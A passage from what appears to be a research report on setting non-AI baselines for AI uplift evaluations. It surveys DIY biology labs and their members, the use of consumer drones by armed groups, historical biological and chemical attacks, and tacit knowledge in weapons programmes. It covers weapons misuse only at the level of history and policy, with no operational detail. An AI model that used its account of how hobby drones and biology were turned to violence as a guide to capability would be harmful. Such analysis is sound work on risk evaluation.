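Volunteers probably wrote rules this specific because AI-written contributions were already arriving or expected soon. But the guidelines don't show how many contributors use AI, or how many of those are hobbyists rather than paid engineers. They also apply to people who write the autopilot software, a much smaller group than those who fly with it.

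The disclosure rule could help evaluators because Google's baseline excludes generative AI, and a record of which changes involved AI would help show what the project's volunteers had produced without it. The record will be incomplete if people ignore the rule, and it won't include contributors who asked a chatbot to explain something and then wrote the code by hand.

In rocketry, neither association's Level 3 procedure mentions AI. A candidate could ask a chatbot to look for mistakes in a design before submitting it, which might save the candidate and the mentors some time. The mentors would still have to approve the project, and someone would have to watch the flight in person.

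## What community biology makes possible

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biology is laboratory work that people do outside universities, companies and government, either at home or in shared spaces called community labs. It is the hobby closest to what biological uplift studies test. The word "hobbyist" is also more misleading here than in any other hobby, because many of the people involved have science degrees and some work in laboratories professionally.

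### From a pub meeting to shared laboratories

The movement began among people already close to professional science. On 24 May 2008, about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss whether molecular biology could be a hobby. According to *About DIYbio.org*, they included a dozen graduate students, several software engineers, a few Harvard and MIT professors, and a teenager who had come with his father. Jason Bobe and Mac Cowell founded DIYbio.org after that meeting. Bobe worked for a Harvard bioengineer and Cowell for iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering. The next year iGEM stopped accepting amateur teams, citing safety liability.

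*Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) links the early growth of community biology to the 2008 recession. Skilled people and recent graduates were looking for something to do, and shrinking biotechnology companies were selling used equipment at prices individuals could afford. Groups that had met in kitchens and garages pooled their money and moved into commercial space. Kuiken (2020) dates the first American community labs to December 2010. Genspace in Brooklyn came first, followed by BioCurious in Silicon Valley.

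Growth since then has been uneven. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) describes a British scene that has declined since about 2016–2017 and now has only a few active spaces, and a livelier one in Germany. Canada's government has encouraged DIY biology as a source of innovation, offering expertise and help with networking. The pandemic temporarily closed many labs. In May 2026, Randall (2026), who co-founded a lab in Durham, North Carolina, told the DIYbio mailing list that the movement "did not die" but had at least partly gone local, which suggests that some members wonder whether it is over.

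### How many labs and members

In 2013 Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet knew of at least 14 community labs in Europe and North America. The main source since then has been a directory that DIYbio.org launched in 2018 and that anyone can edit. In *Reintegrating amateurs into Biology Research*, Danos, de Lange and colleagues found 56 labs worldwide in the directory, 19 of them in the United States. By 2026 the directory listed 64.

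The rise from 56 to 64 may not mean that the number of working labs grew. *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026), the organisation's revived newsletter, reported in August that volunteers had corrected out-of-date entries and merged duplicates. Labs also open and close unannounced, and Danos and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition of a community lab and no figure for how many people use such labs.

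The DIYbio mailing list had 3,300 members in 2013 and more than 5,100 by 2022. But some members may never do an experiment, and they are counted until they leave the list. Randall's lab has only eight or nine active members. If all 64 labs were that size, they would have fewer than 600 active members in total. The big-city labs are probably larger, so the true figure may be a few times higher, but it's still tiny compared with the 323,000 valid drone registrations in the United States.

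### Who the members are

The first survey of the community came from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Grushkin and colleagues received 359 replies between January and March 2013, 82% of them from the United States. Of the respondents, 19% had a doctorate-level degree and another 27% had a master's. In April 2021, Eireiner invited the mailing list to take part in a new survey, noting that nobody had surveyed the community since 2013. *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025) reports the results, which are the newest available.

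| | 2013 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 359 | 152 |
| Replies to the question on workplaces | 305 | 107 |
| Work in a community lab | 46% | 53% |
| Work at home | 26% | 50% in a private home lab |
| Work in a professional lab | 28% | 20% academic, 13% company |

Respondents could name several workplaces. The surveys aren't good evidence that working at home became more common, although the share reporting it was twice as high in the later one. Different people answered each survey, and the second ran from March to November 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping some labs shut.

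In 2021, 92% of respondents had some college education, and 76% had a natural science degree or were studying for one. More than half had worked in academia, and 21% still did. Of the 68 who had never worked in academia, 43% had worked in the life sciences industry. Altogether, roughly three-quarters of respondents had worked for a university or a life sciences company.

Both surveys relied on volunteers who answered online. Well-connected members were more likely to hear about the surveys, and Eireiner warns that her recruitment may have missed people who work alone at home. An evaluator would most like to know about these people, since nobody else sees their work.

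The 2013 survey also asked what respondents had done in the previous two years. Only 13% had carried out what Grushkin and colleagues call a first step in basic bioengineering, and 45% had done a simpler kind of genetic modification. The team compared this to a computer club where few members had ever written a program and fewer than half had installed one that somebody else wrote. Respondents most often described their projects as educational.

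Nearly all the work used organisms that do not cause disease and that people can handle safely on an open bench. Twelve of the 210 people who answered a question about this had worked at the next safety level up, mostly with materials that need extra precautions but do not cause disease on their own.

These figures are more than 13 years old, and a third of the active participants had joined only in the second half of 2012. Grushkin and colleagues expected members to become more skilled, and they probably have. Eireiner's published results are mostly about careers, motives and money, so they don't show how far members' laboratory work has advanced.

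### What a lab adds to reading online

Someone who reads about biology at home can learn what an experiment is for and what should happen. A community lab adds equipment, a room designed for the work and people to ask for help. In 2013, American labs charged about $150 to $300 for a course with 9 to 12 hours of practical work, and roughly $85 to $100 a month for membership. That is cheap compared with a university course. However, 73% of the people who answered a question about obstacles in the 2021 survey had trouble paying for their hobby.

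Even a working scientist can need this kind of help. Scudellari's *Biology Hacklabs* describes Patrik D'haeseleer, a bioinformatician who could analyse the genomes of soil bacteria on a computer but was a novice at basic bench work. He donated to an online appeal that raised $35,000 for a new community lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he has since learned some bench skills. Before that, he would probably have counted as an expert in a written biology test but as a beginner in a laboratory trial.

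Experienced members matter more than the equipment. Danos and colleagues think that written guides and videos can prepare an amateur to collect simple data but are unlikely to prepare one to design and run a research project. Professional scientists learn to do that through long mentoring, one-on-one or in small groups. In community labs the mentors are usually professional scientists or people with advanced degrees, and few of them have free evenings. Members who come in at different times may rarely meet. Some respondents to the 2021 survey listed a lack of training or mentors among their problems.

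Membership in a community lab can mean very different things. Someone who took a single weekend class and someone who spent years working beside a retired biochemist would both tick "community lab" in a survey.

### What labs and suppliers restrain

Community labs also supervise their members. At Genspace, directors assess each new member and project for safety, and they consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when a project is beyond their expertise. BioCurious requires everyone working in its lab to take safety training, whatever their qualifications, and a committee must approve any organism not already on its list. In most labs, directors also approve the materials members buy, bring in or take away.

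In 2011 DIYbio.org held meetings in London and San Francisco, where groups from Europe and the United States drafted two similar codes of ethics. Both call for openness, safe practice and peaceful purposes. The European code also includes modesty ("Know you don't know everything"). Kuiken notes that only a handful of labs existed at the time. Many current members had no part in writing the codes, and DIYbio.org cannot enforce them.

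The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) set out to get to know the American labs. Agents met lab leaders at conferences in 2011 and 2012, and by 2013 most lab directors had a contact at the bureau. These contacts give worried members someone to call and make agents less likely to overreact to harmless projects. But this arrangement depends on people noticing problems and reporting them. Danos and colleagues add that community labs have no agreed model for setting biosafety rules.

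Suppliers also vet customers, using checks designed for universities, companies and government laboratories. In the 2021 survey, 43% of those who answered the question about obstacles had trouble getting supplies. One respondent's lab was in a commercial building for biotechnology companies, but a supplier had classed it as a home and refused to sell to it. Checks like this clearly frustrate legitimate hobbyists, but a survey of hobbyists can't show how well the checks would stop a dangerous customer.

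People who work only at home, 8% of survey respondents in 2013, avoid community labs' rules but still face suppliers' checks. They also lack both supervision and advice, which the same people provide in a community lab.

### The dispute over skill and risk

Since the early 2000s, some scientists and security experts have warned that genetic engineering is becoming easy enough for anybody to use, including terrorists. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, called this a myth, meaning a misleading assumption that shapes policy, but they did not claim there was no threat.

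They argue that such warnings are based on what people can buy or download and leave out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. The warnings also leave out organisation, since advanced biology needs teams with different specialities who can work out together why something failed. Making biology more like engineering would not remove these needs, just as standard aircraft parts don't enable a member of the public to build an airliner.

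Jefferson and colleagues support this with accounts of beginners at work. Students in the iGEM competition get a lot of help from senior academics, and in one team a student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time. Amateurs in London and Manchester struggled with a bench skill that is routine for professionals, and more experienced people in Manchester recalled that it had taken them weeks to learn. Jefferson and colleagues add that the people who do the more sophisticated work in community labs tend to be trained biologists, which fits both surveys.

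These examples show convincingly that reading instructions is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about how long the difficulty lasts. A skill that takes weeks to learn will stop someone on the first evening, but not someone who keeps practicing. The research drew on years of attending scientific and policy meetings, documents, and a one-day workshop with 23 participants. Those methods are good for finding out what officials assume and what specialists think officials have missed, but they cannot show how many amateurs fail or how quickly the others improve.

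The opposing argument is that this gap in practical skill need not be permanent. Beginners can learn at a community lab, which offers classes, equipment and contact with trained scientists. Free university courses online cover the theory, and public project pages take readers through introductory exercises step by step. A motivated person could therefore build real competence without enrolling in a degree.

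This accurately describes what is on offer, but the evidence is mostly a list of opportunities, and a list of classes doesn't show what people can do after taking them. Surveys that find many skilled members don't help much either, because most of those members seem to have trained at university or at work. D'haeseleer did learn at a community lab, but he was already a professional scientist in a neighbouring field. Neither side offers a study that follows untrained newcomers and records how far they got, which is what it would take to show that communities close the gap.

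The two sides are partly talking about different levels of skill. Community labs very probably teach beginners the basics, since their classes are designed to do that and Jefferson and colleagues' own example suggests it takes weeks. Nothing in the surveys suggests that the labs turn untrained people into specialists able to do dangerous work. Grushkin and colleagues judged in 2013 that creating a new disease agent would take the skills of an experienced virologist, and most of the people they surveyed were still learning the basics.

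### Choosing a baseline for biology

Most novices in uplift studies have never visited a community lab. A poll that Grushkin and colleagues cited in 2013 found that 92% of Americans had not heard of DIY biology. Even among people interested enough to answer the 2021 question about obstacles, 38% had no lab nearby. An internet-only control group, which can use websites and search but no AI models, therefore has fairly realistic access to the resources a typical novice would have without AI.

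It is a poor guide to what a member could do, but an evaluator couldn't fix that just by using members as the comparison. If members did much better than novices on a laboratory task, their degrees might explain most of the difference, and the evaluator would be crediting the community with what members learned at university. To measure the community's own contribution, the evaluator would need to compare similar beginners with and without access to a lab, and the surveys don't provide that comparison.

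The comparison also depends on the task. On an introductory exercise that community labs teach in a weekend, a novice who had taken the class would compete well with a novice using a chatbot. Members' past work is little evidence of how they would do on a dangerous task, because nearly all of them work on harmless things and the labs' rules are meant to keep it that way.

It is harder to decide whether general laboratory skills belong in the baseline. Grushkin and colleagues concede that a determined person might learn in a community lab and misuse the skills elsewhere, or deceive other members into helping. As in other hobbies, the baseline for that person should include the ordinary skills but not help with the harmful project. Few people have taken a laboratory class, so this baseline represents an unusual novice. Evaluators who use it should report the result separately from the result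 for someone who has only the internet.

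## Checking the baseline against history

If hobby technology made serious harm easy, some of that harm should have happened before chatbots could help. It did with consumer drones, which armed groups have used to kill people since 2016, though these groups usually had money, territory or a large organisation behind them. Rocketry clubs have no comparable record, and no publicly known case of mass harm has come from community biology.

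The drone cases include both terrorists and volunteers defending an invaded country. Both count because a baseline describes what people could do, whether or not they were right to do it.

### The Islamic State's consumer drones

Terrorists took an interest in model aircraft long before they got much use out of them. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, describes limited experiments and failed plots from the 1990s to 2014. In 2003 an Israeli newspaper reported that members of the Palestinian group Hamas had been discussing model-aeroplane bombs on online forums for months. In 2011 the American authorities stopped Rezwan Ferdaus's plan to attack federal buildings with remote-controlled aircraft. The groups that got furthest in those years, Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, had ties to Iran.

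The Islamic State had no such sponsor. It was filming from drones by August 2014, and in October 2016 a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the aircraft. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) puts the peak in spring 2017, when the group carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. By September, reported sightings had dropped to seven for the month.

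Military officials believed these bombings had killed more than a dozen people. The number of injured is much less certain. Rassler puts it in the dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day. At that rate, the hospital would have passed Rassler's figure within a week or two.

The Islamic State got most of its aircraft from the consumer market. It bought ordinary quadcopters and converted them cheaply, and Rassler cites a description of the conversion as something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". The rest of the programme was well beyond what a high schooler could do. The group held cities with factories and had captured weapons. A committee for military manufacturing oversaw the drones, and operators filled in standard forms for their flights. The group bought from at least 16 firms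 in at least seven countries, sometimes through front companies. Rassler thinks the planning started at least a year before the bombing campaign.

Investigators know an unusual amount about this. Iraqi forces found drone paperwork in Mosul, and American prosecutors produced purchase records in a case against an Islamic State supporter in Maryland. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, used the serial numbers of nine recovered drones to identify some of the sellers. Those sellers did not appear in the court records, so there were probably other supply networks that nobody has traced.

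An armed group with money and territory could bomb people from consumer drones years before AI assistants existed, so this case belongs in a baseline for such groups. It is weak evidence about what one person could have done with the same drone.

### From drone racing to the war in Ukraine

First-person-view (FPV) drones came from hobby racing. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes them as used only by hobbyists until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Economist's *How racing drones are used as improvised missiles in Ukraine* includes a photograph from April 2022 of a volunteer in Lviv working on a drone at a secret location where hobbyists were making weapons for the front.

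Many of the people who joined them had no military background. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, interviewed 12 soldiers, advisers and civilians, and found that the civilians had often worked in finance or software. One instructor called drone building "basically advanced Lego" and claimed to know grandmothers who had produced hundreds. But these volunteers had help. Soldiers at the front gave them feedback, and the same instructor described solving problems in group chats where everyone knew everyone. A good hobby forum gives the same kind of help, though with far less urgency.

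The state then paid for drone production on a scale that volunteers could not have reached. OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a former barista in Kyiv who supervised a workshop making about 100 attack drones a month. By March 2024, according to *On the Horizon*, the Ukrainian military was acquiring at least 50,000 FPV drones a month, the output of 500 such workshops. The government had set aside $2 billion that year to produce at least a million. Ukraine also had only a handful of drone-piloting schools in 2014, but by the end of 2023 more than 30 belonged to a government project, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *War on a budget*.

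Matlack and colleagues conclude that private capital, the military, the government and civilians together pushed drone development far beyond what any non-state group could manage. Russia's defence ministry has also approached hobbyists, organising a meeting with the Russian Drone Racing Federation, according to an analyst cited by The Economist.

The evidence for the volunteers' role is good, since journalists have visited the workshops. The production totals deserve more caution because many come from a government at war, which has reasons to impress its enemy and its donors. The interviewees are anonymous for their own safety. They may not be typical, because the researchers reached the first of them through their university's contacts.

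### Armed groups since 2021

Myanmar comes closer to showing what people can do with consumer drones and the internet. After the army seized power in February 2021, new armed groups formed across the country, many of them short of guns and ammunition. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) traces their early use of drones partly to online videos, downloaded manuals and prewar experience with farm drones. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) also lists open-source knowledge, decentralised sharing networks and widely available commercial components among the causes.

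The first report of a drone attack by the resistance dates from December 2021, within a year of the coup. By July 2025 there had been more than 2,100 drone strike events at over 600 locations, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). ACLED, which records political violence around the world, counts several strikes on one place in a day as a single event and leaves out strikes during battles, so the true number is higher. The report also draws on 17 interviews, including some with resistance members and soldiers who had left the army.

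Even here, the hobby world's contribution is hard to separate from other factors. The new groups fought beside ethnic armies that had decades of experience and, in some cases, their own weapons factories. Specialist units trained other fighters to use drones, and supporters abroad sent money. Long borders with China and Thailand made it fairly easy to import equipment.

The resistance's advantage didn't last, either. The army built its own drone force with help from China and Russia, deployed better jamming equipment and disrupted supplies. A farm drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 two years later, and the resistance launched fewer drone attacks. A baseline can therefore fall as well as rise, even though the videos and manuals stay online.

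Elsewhere the numbers have grown quickly. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. But totals vary widely by source. For Colombia, one count in The Guardian rose from 38 drone attacks in 2024 to 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry's count rose from 61 to 333.

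FPV drones have also reached armed groups outside Ukraine. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham used them in the autumn 2024 offensive that brought it to power in Syria. The group had its own production sites, but *On the Horizon* also cites reports that Ukrainian intelligence had sent it about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators, so this may be partly a case of state support. Lawfare reported in 2025 that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has FPV drones too.

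An individual hobbyist has more in common with a lone attacker than with any of these groups. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone actors and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, helped by how easy the drones are to buy and by manuals that terrorist groups circulate online. This finding concerns attempts rather than successful attacks, and Dass notes that the drones can carry only limited payloads.

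Only part of this history took place without AI assistants. The Islamic State's campaign ended five years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the first attacks in Myanmar and the Lviv workshops also came before it. Most of Ukraine's mass production and the recent spread in Africa and Colombia came after. That later growth doesn't measure AI uplift, because drones were also getting cheaper and easier to fly, and two armies were demonstrating their use every day. It isn't an AI-free baseline either, because some of the people involved may have used chatbots.

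### Rocketry and biology

The best-documented makers of improvised rockets are armed organisations. The Islamic State, for example, made rockets and mortars. Conflict Armament Research inspected its sites in Mosul in 2016 and described "a complex, centrally controlled industrial production system" with quality inspectors. Because the Islamic State was an organisation running factories, we can learn very little from its case about what a member of a rocketry association could do.

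The known biological attacks came from people other than hobbyists. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon with its own medical clinic, deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning, though nobody died. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

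Both attacks happened before DIYbio.org began in 2008, so they couldn't have come from that movement. They do show that biological harm was possible without AI, but the attackers were not much like members of a community lab. One attack was carried out by a commune with modest medical resources and the other, if the FBI was right, by a specialist with access to one of the best-equipped laboratories in the field.

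The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful contrast with hobbyists. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and members with university training in science. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released material in and around Tokyo several times, but no one is known to have died. It then turned increasingly to chemical weapons, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured many more.

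Outsiders know about Aum largely from police investigations, criminal trials and the interviews with imprisoned members that Richard Danzig and colleagues conducted for a 2011 Center for a New American Security report. Aum had more money, space and time than any community lab, and no safety committee to stop it. The failure of its biological weapons programme makes it hard to believe that public information and ordinary equipment were enough to build such a weapon in the 1990s. But Aum is only one organisation, and biological tools have improved a great deal since then.

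### Two government tests

A government can ask people to try something under supervision rather than wait for an attack. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next acquire the bomb. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, the laboratory hired three physicists just out of university. They could use only unclassified sources.

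Within three years they had a design for a "credible nuclear weapon", and one participant called it "truly a do-it-yourself project". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the official conclusion was that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop such a weapon. The Archive, which publishes declassified records, obtained the 1967 summary report in the 1990s.

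The experiment resembles the control half of an uplift study, since trained people worked from public material. But its conclusion was about governments, which can build factories and buy what they need. The physicists produced only a design, which is still far from a weapon. They also weren't amateurs in the ordinary sense, so their success can't be used to set a baseline for novices.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, took a broader approach with a programme called Improv. DARPA's *Mining Everyday Technologies to Anticipate Possibilities* (2016) invited people to identify commercial products that could produce unexpected threats. The agency had previously relied on small groups of specialists, but any such group could cover only "a small slice of the available possibilities", it explained in the full announcement, reprinted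 by the trade publisher I-Connect007.

Defense One's *DARPA wants a leg-up on off-the-shelf weapons* (2016) reported that the chosen participants would refine their ideas in a short feasibility study while competing to build prototypes. DARPA would then test some of these in detail. A follow-on programme, now complete, looked at small systems that combined commercial components with open-source software. The summary of DARPA's *Improv 2* states that cheap technology and global access to knowledge have put sophisticated capabilities "in the hands of hobbyists across the world". This claim was the reason for running the programme rather than one of its findings.

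Improv was designed to find the worst threats that inventive experts could come up with. That is useful for a military planning its defences, but its best prototype would be far too strong a baseline for ordinary hobbyists.

### Cronin's argument about open innovation

In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and security, offers a general explanation for cases like the Islamic State's. She contrasts the "closed" innovation of the twentieth century, when armies and their contractors developed the most destructive technology, with the "open" innovation that commerce now drives. Ordinary people can get drones, 3D printers, synthetic biology and AI, and with them means of violence that only states used to have. Cronin sees this as the latest stage of an old pattern, in which dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle also spread far beyond the people their inventors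 had in mind. She judges that governments are failing in their attempts to keep the new technologies from violent groups.

The drone cases fit this argument well. Small quadcopters were a consumer product before they were a common weapon, and hundreds of armed groups now use drones. If Cronin is right, the baseline was rising before AI assistants appeared and would have kept rising without them. An evaluator who only compared attacks in 2026 with attacks in 2021 would then credit AI with changes that came from cheaper hardware.

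Biology fits less well, and Jefferson and colleagues had already criticised similar reasoning in that field for leaving out skill and teamwork. Even for drones, the size of the change is open to dispute. Matlack and colleagues call FPV drones evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and mention other researchers who think drones help defenders more than attackers. Their account of Ukraine also suggests that states can gain more from open technology than armed groups do, because a state can pay for a million copies.

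Another problem with arguing from dynamite and the Kalashnikov is that both are inventions that did arm rebels. A fair test would also count accessible technologies that hardly armed anybody. Sport rocketry might be one, though the associations' controls on large motors may partly explain why it has no comparable record. Cronin's account is persuasive about how a technology can spread to violent groups, but much less useful for predicting which one will.

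### The attempts nobody counts

Historical cases are mostly attacks that somebody noticed. Health officials first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers, and it emerged about a year later that the outbreak was deliberate. Aum's biological attempts were even less visible, and became public only after police raided the sect in 1995. If the sect had never attacked the subway, those attempts might still be unknown. A person who gives up after two months of work in a garage leaves even less evidence.

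Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. Three known successes would mean a rate of 30% if ten people had tried and 0.3% if a thousand had. Police files don't provide the number of failures, because they mainly cover people who were caught, and an arrest doesn't show whether the plan would have worked.

A clean record is also ambiguous, because it may reflect a lack of intent as much as a lack of ability. In simplified form:

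expected incidents = number of people with access × share who try × share of attempts that succeed

The table applies this to two invented communities of 10,000 people each.

| Invented community | People who try | Success rate without AI | Expected incidents without AI | Expected incidents if AI raises the success rate to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: able but peaceful | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
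| B: willing but unable | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 60 |

The two would have similar histories, very possibly with no incidents. Yet AI would add almost nothing to the danger in A and would multiply it by 120 in B. Community biologists look more like A in their intentions. That is reassuring about the members, but it doesn't show how well a malicious outsider with the same access would do.

The small number of hobbyists also makes their record weaker evidence. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has never happened among n people, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. If none of the roughly 5,100 people on the DIYbio mailing list has ever caused mass harm, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,700, which would be alarming for a harm that could kill thousands. The real rate is probably far lower, but we can't establish that from the clean record alone.

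Known successes are more informative than the absence of known cases, because anything people did in 2017 was possible with the tools of 2017. Under OpenAI's test of whether a harm is "net new", for instance, a company couldn't easily argue that AI had made it possible for a rich armed group to bomb soldiers from consumer drones. It could still argue that AI had made this possible for a novice acting alone. The historical cases can't settle that, because nobody knows how many novices had already tried and failed.

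## Allowing for skill that cannot be read

People can have complete instructions for a task and still fail at it, because some of the skill was never written down. They lack tacit knowledge, which, according to Jefferson and colleagues, warnings about amateur biology leave out. If much of a skill passes only from person to person, a control group that can only read won't learn that part, and a chatbot user may not either, however good the chatbot's explanations are.

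### From Polanyi to a laser that nobody could copy

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist working in Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". His motive was partly political. According to Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science. He argued that only scientists could manage research, because their knowledge was too personal for any state to possess. Other people had to find out how much the idea explained in practice.

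In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other laboratories had been trying to achieve. The next year the sociologist Harry Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, for a study published as *The TEA Set* (1974). He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. They had learned through visits, phone calls and colleagues who moved from one laboratory to another.

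One reason was that the scientists with working lasers didn't fully understand them, so they couldn't tell a visitor which details mattered. One team believed that it had to machine a certain part very precisely, and found this impossible. It didn't know that such precision was unnecessary. Another British laboratory had filed the part roughly into shape, an American one had used lengths of banister rail, and both lasers worked.

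Other information failed to spread because scientists withheld it. Those who feared competition answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove the work was real but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins therefore has convincing evidence that papers weren't enough in practice, but a weaker case that they never could be. He was careful on this point, and mentions a later article that was far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers, though an American team that decided to follow it began by phoning the authors.

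Collins's later paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) describes a slower case, a Russian measurement that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge.

### Hands, judgement and teams

Tacit knowledge covers several abilities that people acquire in different ways. The most familiar is bodily skill. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give the example of cycling, which most people can do but few can explain. A drone racer's control of the sticks is also a bodily skill that people can't learn from a manual.

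Judgement takes longer to acquire and is harder to see. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer, and that the country had only about 50 at the height of the Cold War. These designers had enormous computer simulations, but those MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the simulations did not replace human judgement. A rocketry mentor who decides that a design isn't ready to fly uses the same kind of judgement on a much smaller project.

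Some knowledge belongs to a group. Collins and Evans distinguish this collective knowledge from bodily knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*. Members of a good team know who can solve which problem, understand one another's technical language and remember what went wrong last time. An organisation can lose this knowledge even if it keeps all its documents. After the Cold War, for example, the United States had trouble making a material for its missile warheads again because skilled staff had retired. A trial that tests people one at a time can't show what AI would add to a team, or whether AI could replace one.

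### What held past weapons programmes back

The strongest claim about tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the bomb, because anyone who wanted one would have to repeat much of the original learning.

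Their evidence includes how long other countries took to copy the Americans. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of an American bomb, first-rate physicists and Stalin's full support, yet it needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer, even though British scientists had worked on the American project.

Those delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to create a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis offers a comparison within the United States, which opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952. Its designers could read everything the first laboratory had written, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying new designs, so inexperience only partly explains the failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people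 willing to take short cuts might produce a crude device reasonably quickly.

Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, makes a similar case for biology. She disputes "deskilling", the idea that automation and ready-made materials are opening advanced biology to people with little training. One published experiment alarmed officials because the scientists used commercially available materials. Vogel found that the experiment worked only after the scientists developed a feel for one step, and that people without that feel failed to repeat it even with written instructions and the same materials. She also cites long-term studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful. These were commercial innovations, and copying something that already works should usually be quicker.

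Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect whose biological attacks failed. She did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan on the former Soviet programme and interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. She concludes that such programmes rarely achieved as much as their budgets would suggest. Teams lost knowledge when they moved or split up, and secrecy stopped people from learning from one another. Soviet managers rewarded correct procedure, and some scientists faked results. The Americans had more freedom but coordinated their work badly.

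Other scholars reviewed the book favourably in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) but found some weaknesses. Alexander Montgomery wanted clearer criteria for calling a programme a success or a failure. He also thought the Soviet programme had so many problems that its disappointing results couldn't show what genetic engineering might achieve under better management. Lynn Eden noted that the Soviet Union produced very large stocks of biological agents despite its bad organisation.

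For advanced work, these histories are a good reason to set the baseline well below "everything in the published literature". They are harder to apply to hobbyists, because an amateur working alone doesn't have to deal with rival ministries or frightened managers but also has no colleagues to help.

### The case that the barrier is overstated

The opposing argument is that people often assume knowledge can't be written down just because nobody has done so. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey make this argument in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because experts can put much of it into words and AI models can coach a novice.

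The usual definition of tacit knowledge allows for skill that cannot be put into words. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's description of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also allows for both kinds. She writes that people could express some tacit knowledge, but they need direct contact to discover what the other person is missing. She describes the rest as too unconscious or too complex for words, so passing it on takes a long collaboration. The details that the laser scientists withheld from visitors were easy to express, unlike a racing pilot's reflexes.

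Tacit knowledge can also stop mattering. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built that skill into machines, and today's users only need training on the machine. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

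He also describes how amateur radio taught such skills on a national scale. Between the world wars, he writes, almost every technically minded man in the United States took it up. Future physicists learned to solder, read circuit diagrams and work out why a radio had failed, and universities built on those skills. A baseline for American physicists in 1940 that counted only their degrees would have left out some of their skills. But the same physicists badly underestimated how hard it would be to build the bomb, so a good general grounding did not make the specialised work easy.

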